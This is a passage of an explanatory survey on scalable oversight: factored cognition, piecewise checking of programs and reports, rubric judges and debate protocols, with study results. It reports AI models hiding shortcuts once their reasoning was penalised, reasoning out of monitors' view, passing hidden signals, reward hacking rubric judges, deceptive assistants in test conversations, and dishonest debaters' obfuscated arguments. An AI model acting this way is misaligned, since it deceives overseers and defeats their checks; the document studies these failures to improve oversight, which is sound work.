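| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

Splitting improved the correlation for all three models, but only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. On Qwen3.5-27B, Luo and colleagues counted 12 details that strongly affected the answers but that the explanations rarely cited, and splitting did not reduce that number. The gain is much less impressive than the one in 2023, though these models are fairly small and the largest ones might behave differently.

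*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models write shorter reasoning when a problem is surrounded by irrelevant text than when it appears by itself. A call that receives only its own subtask may therefore also give an inspector more reasoning to check.

### The calls that see everything

Luo and colleagues point out that the method has a weakness because the model still sees the whole input when it chooses the subquestions. In the nursing case, a splitter that favours women could ask about problem-solving when the younger candidate is a woman and about experience when the older candidate is. Isolated workers would answer either question honestly. The record would show sensible subquestions with true answers, even though the splitter's choice of subquestions was biased.

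An overseer can't tell from one record whether the candidates' genders affected the choice of subquestions. To check, someone would have to swap the genders, run the splitter again, and compare the two sets of subquestions. This is easy when the splitter is a model, but the overseer must first suspect that gender played a part.

Luo and colleagues' removal method works without anyone naming a suspected influence in advance. The model first answers the question and explains its answer. A second model lists the details in the question and deletes every one that the explanation didn't cite. For example, if the explanation never mentioned gender, the shortened question omits the candidates' genders. The original model then answers the shortened question in a fresh call. On Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6.

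Removing details is an incomplete remedy, because deleting one detail can change the meaning of others, and the second model can misjudge what the explanation cited. Qwen3.5-9B also cited different details each time it answered, so the method deleted different details on each run and introduced about as many hidden influences as it removed. Removal also doesn't help when an explanation cites a detail the model never used.

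The call that combines the answers has the same freedom as the splitter. In the 2023 experiment, its input included the original question with the user's wrong suggestion, which may explain part of the nine points that factored decomposition still lost. A developer can replace this call with a fixed rule, as Ought did to combine the answers about each paragraph in its placebo recipe. A rule has no hidden preferences, but few people would trust one to weigh a nurse's experience against her other skills.

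Even in a small, isolated call, a model can do a lot of reasoning that it doesn't write down. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Ought gave its human workers ten minutes per subtask, so a model could now do a whole subtask of that size without showing any of its reasoning.

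That weakens one of Stuhlmüller and Byun's arguments, that keeping each component small would limit the computation people can't inspect. The change may also be partly deliberate. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. A pipeline still records what each call received and returned. Even when the reasoning in between is unreadable, an investigator can use this record to see which information a call could have used, though not how the call used it.

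### What Google's accidental penalty implies

Written reasoning is already useful for supervising models. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a model could detect cheating on programming tasks far better by reading another model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions and outputs, even when the monitoring model was the weaker of the two. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this way of monitoring models may be fragile and that developers' decisions could destroy it.

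*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental example from Google, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

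In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Both runs were small, and the one with the penalty was not part of any production model.

Drawing on similar findings from OpenAI, Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train on a model's results and never on the reasoning they use to catch misbehaviour. This conflicts less than it seems to with Ought's recommendation to train on reasoning, because Google's model evidently still had something to gain from shortcuts and could avoid the penalty by leaving out the evidence. In a strictly process-based system, a worker gains nothing from the final score. It is rewarded for giving a good subanswer, which the next worker needs.

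The Google result is therefore a warning about mixed systems, in which developers reward the final score and also penalise steps that look bad. It doesn't show that rewarding good subanswers makes a pipeline deceptive. Many real pipelines are likely to become mixed systems, though. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that developers can almost always improve a system on a given measure by training all its parts together, and that the parts soon lose their separate meanings. They hoped that a process-based system might reject such changes to itself. A reader replied that maintainers under pressure to raise the score would have little reason to build in that refusal.

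Training on the final score could also turn readable steps into private signals between models, even without a penalty. Suppose a developer rewards a splitter when its subquestions help a second model choose the right option, as in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing*, and trains the second model on the same score. The splitter might start asking about the correct option first, and the second model might learn to choose whichever option comes first. The subquestions would look normal to a person reading the record, but their answers would no longer affect the final choice.

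The order of the subquestions or the wording of the messages between calls may carry information that readers can't see. A developer can test for this by shuffling the subquestions, or by having another model reword each message before passing it on. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier study of Claude that paraphrased the model's reasoning in a similar way. If accuracy falls although the meaning has stayed the same, the order or wording was carrying hidden information. Accuracy might also fall because the rewording lost a detail the next call needed, so someone would still have to compare the messages.

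## Does piecewise checking work on long outputs today?

A model's hidden reasoning matters less if people can find the mistakes in the finished program or report itself. But the work may take hours to read. A language model could divide it into parts for people to check, and two studies that tried this got very different results.

### Splitting programs so that people can repair them

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked programmers to repair 30 programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems and that failed some of their tests. Competition programs are often a single dense block of code, so a model rewrote each of the 30 as several named functions with short descriptions. The researchers compared outputs on test cases to check that the rewriting had not changed what the program did.

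A program can be split in many ways, and some of them make it harder to follow. To find out which ones help, the researchers had people repair programs that models had split differently, and measured the "assistive value" of each split:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(*A*ₜ) d*t*

Here *A*ₜ is the program after *t* minutes of repair, and eval is the share of tests it passes. Suppose a program starts by passing half its tests and someone fixes it completely after 10 of 30 minutes. The value is 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 25. If the repair takes 25 minutes, the value is 17.5. A split therefore scores well if people can repair the program fully and quickly.

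Participants also wrote down what had helped or hindered them. The researchers chose five pairs of splits to put in GPT-4's prompt as examples. Each pair had a better and a worse version, along with the comments that explained the difference. GPT-4 then criticised a first attempt at splitting a new program, wrote several revisions, and picked the most promising one.

Thirty Python programmers spent 177 hours on repairs. Eleven were experts, six of them medallists in national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve problems of medium difficulty but rarely hard ones.

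| Participants | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, split program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With the splits, the share of problems that non-experts solved rose by 33.3 percentage points, which more than doubled it. Wen and colleagues describe this as solving 33.3% more problems, which understates the improvement. Non-experts also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach programs that passed 68% of the tests. They did about as well with the splits as experts did without them. Nearly all the benefit came from hard problems.

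More splitting was not always better. A mechanical rule that put every loop and every "if" statement into its own function produced the most functions and the simplest ones, but people found the result less useful than GPT-4's learned splits. Programmers also could not identify helpful splits by looking at them. They were right 49.5% of the time when asked which of two splits would lead to a better repair, while GPT-4 with the examples was right 78.1% of the time. Asking people which layout they preferred would probably have taught a developer little.

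In one game about piles of stones, the original program tested several special cases in one long condition. The learned split gave each case its own function, one for empty piles and another for piles of equal size. When people saw the cases listed separately, they quickly noticed that a third case was missing. Ought's judges had not noticed this kind of gap in the argument about the film banned in China.

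But these programmers had the whole program and the whole problem in front of them, while each of Ought's judges saw a single step. The study is good evidence for dividing up work so that one person can follow it, though it doesn't test whether isolated workers could do the same. Participants could also submit a repair and see whether it passed the hidden tests, which an overseer usually can't do. The study didn't include programs with subtle errors of the kind people tend to overlook.

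The splits also helped models check programs. On one set of problems, GPT-4's judgements of whether its own programs worked were correct 10.2% of the time when it saw the originals and 42.9% when it saw the split versions. Even with the split versions, it was wrong more often than right.

### A conversation about gardening

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried splitting on a much wider range of work in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions about long stories, obscure facts, advanced science, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people answered the questions without help from the researchers' system. Their majority vote was right on 49.9% of the test questions, compared with 68.9% for the model GPT-5-mini.

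The researchers then tried using people only where the model reported low confidence. GPT-5-mini split a question into subtasks, answered each one, and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Any subtask rated below 0.8 went to a person. The model then combined its own answers and the person's into a final answer. It produced 8.86 subtasks per question on average and sent 20% of them to people.

A separate group of 59 people took part in this condition, which covered only the questions on which GPT-5-mini had been least confident. The table gives the number of correct answers on the 122 of these that the researchers kept for testing:

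| Questions | Number | People alone | Model alone | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Deception (three collections) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
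| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Overall, splitting did worse than either people or the model alone. It beat unaided people by 10, 25 and 18 percentage points on the first three kinds of question, but only the first is a clear case of people and the model helping each other. Questions of that kind required several facts, such as which politician joined a council in the year of two other events. People could look up each fact on the web, and they received nearly half the subtasks.

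On the long stories, the model did almost all the work, and people received just 0.5% of the subtasks. Its score was exactly the same as when it worked alone, so the 25-point gain mainly shows that the model was better than unaided people at these questions. The 18-point gain on the specialist questions comes from two correct answers.

The 41.7-point drop on GPQA Diamond also comes from a few questions, since correct answers fell from six to one. Many of the questions require combining several pieces of expert knowledge, for instance to work out a molecule's structure from measurements and then its symmetry. Sometimes the model was confident about every subtask, sent none to a person, and got the final answer wrong. The comparison may also overstate how well the unaided people did, because the correct option always came first in the list, although Xu and colleagues doubt this made much difference.

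The deception questions, which asked people and the model to decide whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously, failed for another reason. GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about the assistant's ostensible work instead of its suspicious behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account while doing office work. The model wrote 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and confidently answered all of them itself.

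In both cases, the model created no subtask to check whether the assistant was being deceptive. It had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question it was supposed to answer. In a third set of conversations, the subtasks did check the false claim that the assistant was promoting, but the subtasks given to people covered sources and other possible motives, not deception.

All 17 final answers were wrong, although guessing on this yes-or-no question would have got about half right. A third or more of the conversations in each full collection were innocent, so even a system that called every conversation innocent should usually have got some right. The combined answers may often have been about gardening or spreadsheets, without giving a yes or no.

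Someone who sees only the question about cats can't tell that nobody is looking at the link. Noticing the omission requires comparing the list of subtasks with the original question, which is quick if the list is short.

Sending uncertain subtasks to people didn't help either. In two of the three deception collections, people received only 2% to 4% of the subtasks. The model's confidence on deception questions was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so sending people only the low-confidence subtasks would have missed many of its mistakes.

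Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask, for each part of a conversation, whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which would keep the question in view but require each person to read everything. They had not tested either suggestion.

Each kind of question in this test had only 11 to 46 examples, and all the participants were lay people, who were unlikely to do well on graduate chemistry. The comparison across all 952 test questions was also weak. The best combination of people and model scored 0.4 points more than the model alone, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an improvement that small.

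It is also unclear whether splitting kept people from relying too much on the model. In another condition, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the whole question, and when the model was wrong they adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues found no such pattern with subtasks and attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers. But elsewhere they describe an interface that showed the model's proposed answer to every subtask. Either way, people given subtasks did hardly better than unaided people on questions the model got wrong (20.5% correct against 19.3%).

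### Checking one claim at a time

People are too slow and expensive to check most of what models write, so developers usually give the pieces to other models. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text such as a biography into statements that each contain one fact, then scores the text by the share of statements that a trusted source supports. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" becomes one statement about the place and another about the year. In *Factored Verification*, published the same year, Charlie George and Andreas Stuhlmüller applied a similar idea to summaries of research papers, using a model to check each claim against the papers.

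This suits factored cognition because a worker can usually check a date without reading the rest of the biography. The splitter only has to make each statement self-contained, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie".

But the score covers only what the text contains. A biography of Curie that left out her Nobel Prizes could still get 100%, and a writer could raise a poor score by adding easy facts. A claim may also be true but irrelevant to the reader's question.

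Some claims can't be checked from the material a judge has been given, such as whether a recommended dose matches current prescribing rules. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe judges that look up sources, run code or inspect files before reaching a verdict. They found that this extra checking improved results on some existing tests but not others. The approach is attractive for piecewise checking because a worker who can look things up depends less on what the splitter passed on.

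### Turning "replicate this paper" into 8,316 criteria

Claim-by-claim checking doesn't work for software, because software has to perform tasks as well as state true things. Evaluators therefore often use a rubric, which is a list or tree of small criteria. One of the most detailed examples is *PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in which AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt.

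The researchers wrote a tree of requirements for each paper together with one of its authors. This is a simplified branch from the tree for a paper on reinforcement learning:

- The paper has been reproduced.
  - The necessary methods have been implemented.
    - The model's architecture has been implemented.
      - The encoder network has been implemented.
        - The encoder rescales each reward to between 0 and 1 and sorts it into one of 32 bins.

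They kept splitting the requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The trees have 8,316 of these final criteria in total, ranging from 69 in the smallest tree to 1,963 in the largest. Some cover whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code ran, and others whether it produced the paper's results.

A judge marks each final criterion as pass or fail. Every requirement is weighted by importance, and the score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a tree has three main branches: preparing the data (weight 1), implementing the methods (weight 3) and matching the results (weight 2). An attempt that scores 100%, 80% and 0% on these gets (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0)/6 = 57% overall, even though it reproduced none of the results.

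The rubric gives partial credit so that researchers can measure progress before any agent can replicate a whole paper. But the score then depends heavily on how the criteria are weighted. Only 566 of the 8,316 criteria, about 7%, concern results. One agent, based on OpenAI's o1, scored 43.4% when graded only on the code it had written, compared with 24.4% on the full rubric. The two scores were only weakly related across its attempts.

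Scores at the upper levels of the tree are calculated from the scores below them, without further judgement. To make this possible, the rubric writers try to ensure that a requirement holds whenever everything beneath it does. This moves the hard work to writing the rubric, which took several weeks per paper. In 2025, models could not yet write reliable rubrics of this kind by themselves.

To test model judges, Starace and colleagues had people grade attempts at five papers, then compared the judges' decisions on each criterion:

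| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | $120 |
| o3-mini | 83% | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | $830 |

An expert would cost about $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. The researchers chose o3-mini, which disagreed with people on about one criterion in six. These models are old now, and the researchers expected judges to improve. They also pointed out that rubrics for better judges would not need to be divided so finely, which would save much of the work of writing them.

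The judge had more context than a worker in strict factored cognition. For each criterion, it saw the paper, related requirements and the most relevant files. That should help it understand what a criterion is for, but the results therefore don't show how well an isolated judge would do. The test also didn't include agents that were trying to fool the judge.

### Long reports are harder to judge than single criteria

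Many long outputs have no 15-minute criteria that experts agree on. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how often model judges agreed with experts about which of two texts was better or whether an answer was correct. The texts were research reports, surveys of scientific literature, stories, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning, and they averaged more than 9,000 tokens.

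The judges averaged 56% across all settings, compared with 50% for guessing between two texts. The best judge, Qwen3-Max with reference material such as an expert's answer, reached 67%. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

Giving a judge a rubric raised average agreement with experts from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it on the medical reviews and the content of the scientific surveys. Reference material helped most when there was a definite answer to compare against, raising agreement on the long chains of reasoning from 55% to 82%. Longer texts were harder to judge in some collections but not others, so length was only part of the problem.

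The mistakes suggest that a model judge may also overrate a detailed answer that says little about the central issue. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and covered the software in great detail, but had only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Checking the answer claim by claim might not have helped, since the general information about the software could all be correct. A rubric would have helped if its author had realised that the orientation was the central issue and given it enough weight.

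### Adding up the marks or requiring every one

PaperBench averages its criteria, while Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought's rule rejects more good work as the number of steps grows, and rubrics have many more criteria than Ought's arguments had steps. Under that rule, a judge who was right about each criterion 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would accept a perfect replication of the PaperBench paper with 69 criteria only half the time. A few mistakes change an average only slightly, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

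Averages have a different weakness when one fault can ruin the whole. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the usual formula for combining marks. Each criterion has a weight *w*, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault, and a mark *g*, which is 1 if the judge finds it and 0 otherwise. The score is

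*R* = [Σ₊ *w*·*g* + Σ₋ |*w*|·(1 − *g*)] / Σ |*w*|,

where Σ₊ adds up the desired features, Σ₋ the faults, and the last sum covers all the criteria.

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives five points each for explaining the causes, listing warning signs, advising when to see a doctor, and using plain language. Recommending a dangerous dose of medicine is a fault with a weight of −5, and an answer that avoids it earns five points. An answer that has all four desired features but recommends a dangerous dose scores 20/25, or 80%. An answer that recommends a safe dose but doesn't explain the causes also scores (15 + 5)/25, or 80%.

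The weakest-link rule can't separate these answers either, because it rejects both. This protects the child from the overdose but discards a safe and useful answer over a minor omission. The rule is also a poor training signal, since a model that fixes nine faults out of ten gets the same result as one that fixes none.

A sensible compromise is to reject an output for any of a few faults and average the scores for everything else. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar system, which combines criteria in a hierarchy with special handling for critical violations, such as endless repetition or answering in the wrong language. It also checks criteria with ordinary programs where it can and gives the model judge only the context needed for each remaining criterion.

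Someone still has to decide which faults are critical, and neither an average nor the weakest-link rule can penalise a fault that is missing from the rubric.

### What a model learns from its rubric

That omission matters more when developers use rubrics to train models as well as test them. HealthBench, an OpenAI test from 2025, has 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Developers now train models on similar rubrics by using the combined score as the reward, which extends reinforcement learning to questions without a single correct answer. This also rewards the model for exploiting whatever the rubric or its judge misses.

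Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. The judge that set the reward was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models then judged the same answers by the same rubrics, without affecting the training.

With the weaker training judge, the reward kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had only recently begun to mark as satisfied. In medicine, the share of these that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the better training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain.

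Most of the undeserved credit came from three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. The judge sometimes gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, such as naming a drug and its dose. It sometimes credited something the answer only implied. And it sometimes accepted a general mention of the right topic in place of a specific claim. The better judge made far fewer mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. The first kind of mistake seems the easiest to fix by further splitting, since a two-part criterion can become two criteria.

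Splitting criteria can't fix what happened next. The researchers had the three strong judges compare the medical model trained with the better judge to the original model. Using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the *original* on 78.4%. They also rated both models on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
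|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can be misleading or tedious. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't retrain the model with more balanced rubrics. They also ran each version only once, and all the judges were models, which may miss the same problems.

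*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other ways models get higher scores from rubric judges, including flattery, wordiness and praising their own answers. None of these makes an answer more useful, and a judge that marks one criterion at a time may never check whether the answer has become unpleasant to read.

A developer could detect some of this by regularly asking strong judges for an overall opinion, but that is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped improving at about the same time as the strong judges' scores, while the weaker judge's reward continued to rise. A developer could use this measure to decide when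 to stop training, but it tracks how well the model follows the rubric and can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template that satisfies all of them. This makes the known criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add missing ones. To add those, someone has to read whole answers from time to time, notice what has gone wrong, and write a criterion for it.

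## How can a false conclusion survive when every piece has been checked?

A judge can ask the right questions, receive a complete argument and still accept a false conclusion. In a debate, this can happen if the opponent fails to find the faulty step. Researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in the second half of 2019.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between two people who understood a physics problem, in front of a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than calculation. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same.

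The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target this high because a small improvement over a baseline would not show that honesty had a clear advantage. The first debates, free-form exchanges of up to 350 characters a turn, didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. They also broke problems down in misleading ways and then made only true statements about the parts, much as true subclaims supported the false claim about the film banned in China.

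The researchers therefore made the debates more like a decomposition tree. Each side supported its answer with two to four short claims, the other side objected, and the next round dealt with just one objection. The last round should have concerned a very narrow point, and whoever won it won the whole debate.

Short claims turned out to be ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and the tub would overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning made the challenged claim true.

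To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination. A debater could ask an earlier copy of the opponent what a phrase meant, and the copy would not know which claim was now under attack. For human debaters, who can't be copied, the researchers suggested questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Cross-examination seemed to help with ambiguous wording, but it couldn't expose a mistake that neither debater could find.

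### When neither side can find the mistake

Beth Barnes, who worked on the experiments, ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Without friction, the pipes had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes could also argue for a wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster). As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not identify the faulty step.

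Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (December 2020). It contains a few bad steps among many good ones. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are bad. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

For example, when a large number is the product of two primes, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can split the possible factors into two ranges and say that neither range contains an actual factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which could take impossibly long. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, because the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors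 is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

In their general recipe, the dishonest debater chooses a related claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is false, at least one of these two steps must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater supports each step in the same way, splitting it into two more. In a version that uses formal logic, seven rounds produce 128 steps, exactly one of which is false.

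Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake, and would have to check 90 steps to have a 90% chance. An opponent who knew where the mistake was could point to it, but here the opponent can only guess.

Now suppose that the argument is sound and that its opponent is the dishonest one. The opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere but admits to not knowing where. The judge hears almost the same debate in both cases:

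| | Sound argument | One hidden mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One random step is correct | 100% | 99% |
| Ten random steps are all correct | 100% | 90% |
| A fallible judge accepts one random step | 95% | 94.1% |

The last row assumes that the judge accepts 95% of correct steps and 5% of wrong ones. A judge who accepts the argument whenever the opponent can't locate a mistake will nearly always accept the false argument, while a judge who rejects it in those cases will also reject sound arguments.

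Honest arguments in the physics debates could be just as unwieldy. Two had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. The largest disagreement about a final claim was between probabilities of 96% and about 100%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

### Why better rules did not solve it

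The researchers fixed several other problems. They let debaters argue about whether a set of true claims really supported the answer, and they deducted a little from a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next, which discouraged endless repetition. They also screened judges, who had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, to show that the physics would be difficult for them.

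Another change rewarded debaters for accurate probabilities. If the honest debater says a claim is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the more confident answer looks better 98% of the time. A suitable scoring rule penalises overconfidence heavily when the claim is false. But if an argument has one bad step in 100, that penalty applies only in the rare debate that reaches the bad step.

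Both sides could write out their whole arguments and have someone check every step, but this only works for arguments short enough to write out, and debate was supposed to remove that limit. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust only small arguments or very robust ones. In a robust argument, for example, the conclusion might fail only if at least 30 of its 100 supporting claims are wrong. If the conclusion is false, ten random checks then have about a 98% chance of finding a wrong claim. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

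They thought the same problem might limit amplification. A model that splits a question can include subquestions that its assistant doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree may look good until someone works through all of it.

### Estimating doubt without finding the mistake

The theory originally assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find any mistake. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But this debater has to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

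The prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, and revised in July 2026, keeps the single path but gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits the case for the answer into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
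4. Alice splits that subclaim, and Bob estimates the new parts. If these estimates imply that the earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice said, Alice gains points at Bob's expense. If they imply the opposite, Alice loses points.
5. At the end of the path, a person judges a small claim directly, which settles whether Bob's last estimate was too high or too low.

Consider the 100-step argument again, treating all the steps as subclaims in one round. Bob doesn't know which step is wrong, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know either. If she picks a step and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Her average gain is

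0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Bob has made the lie unprofitable without finding the mistake.

If the argument is sound and Bob gives the same estimates, Alice gains 0.01 whichever step she picks. This is a small penalty for Bob for rejecting a true answer. If all 100 steps are necessary and Bob maintains that exactly one is false, a 1% doubt about each step is enough to reject the conclusion completely.

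The method therefore requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. When four subclaims are all necessary, ρ is 4, because a 25% doubt about each can be enough to reject the conclusion. For the 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. When any three of four subclaims are sufficient, ρ is 2, because at least two must be wrong for the argument to fail, so the doubts must reach 50% each to reject the conclusion.

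In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

### What the proof covers

The proof has two parts. First, if an honest prover knows the answers to all its own subclaims and can split the problem in a stable way, it can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) over *d* levels of splitting, whatever the estimator does. Second, for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to this amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so a prover that lies more often earns less. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover.

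The second part doesn't require stability. The method tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are true, which limits its usefulness but protects against false arguments. Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With four subclaims per question and five levels, an opponent choosing branches at random would need about 4⁵ = 1,024 debates to find a single mistake. If ρ is 2, training needs on the order of 2⁵ = 32 debates to get a useful signal.

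However, Alice can't offer many subclaims at once, because the bound on Bob's computing power contains the factor 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct the strategy, because every step requires knowing the true answers, so training would have to find such a strategy some other way.

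Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs often aren't stable, because one wrong step can ruin them, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check proofs instead. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, said that independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but a judge would need some reason to believe the evidence is independent. Irving also said that the method, like the original form of debate, can fail if the prover is more capable than its opponent.

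Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, because the method does not solve the examples from 2020. Barnes did accept that the honest debaters in those experiments might have found more stable arguments by using more independent evidence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since presented a simpler method with guarantees in the worst case as well as on average, but it works for exactly the same class of stable problems.

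### Trials with language models

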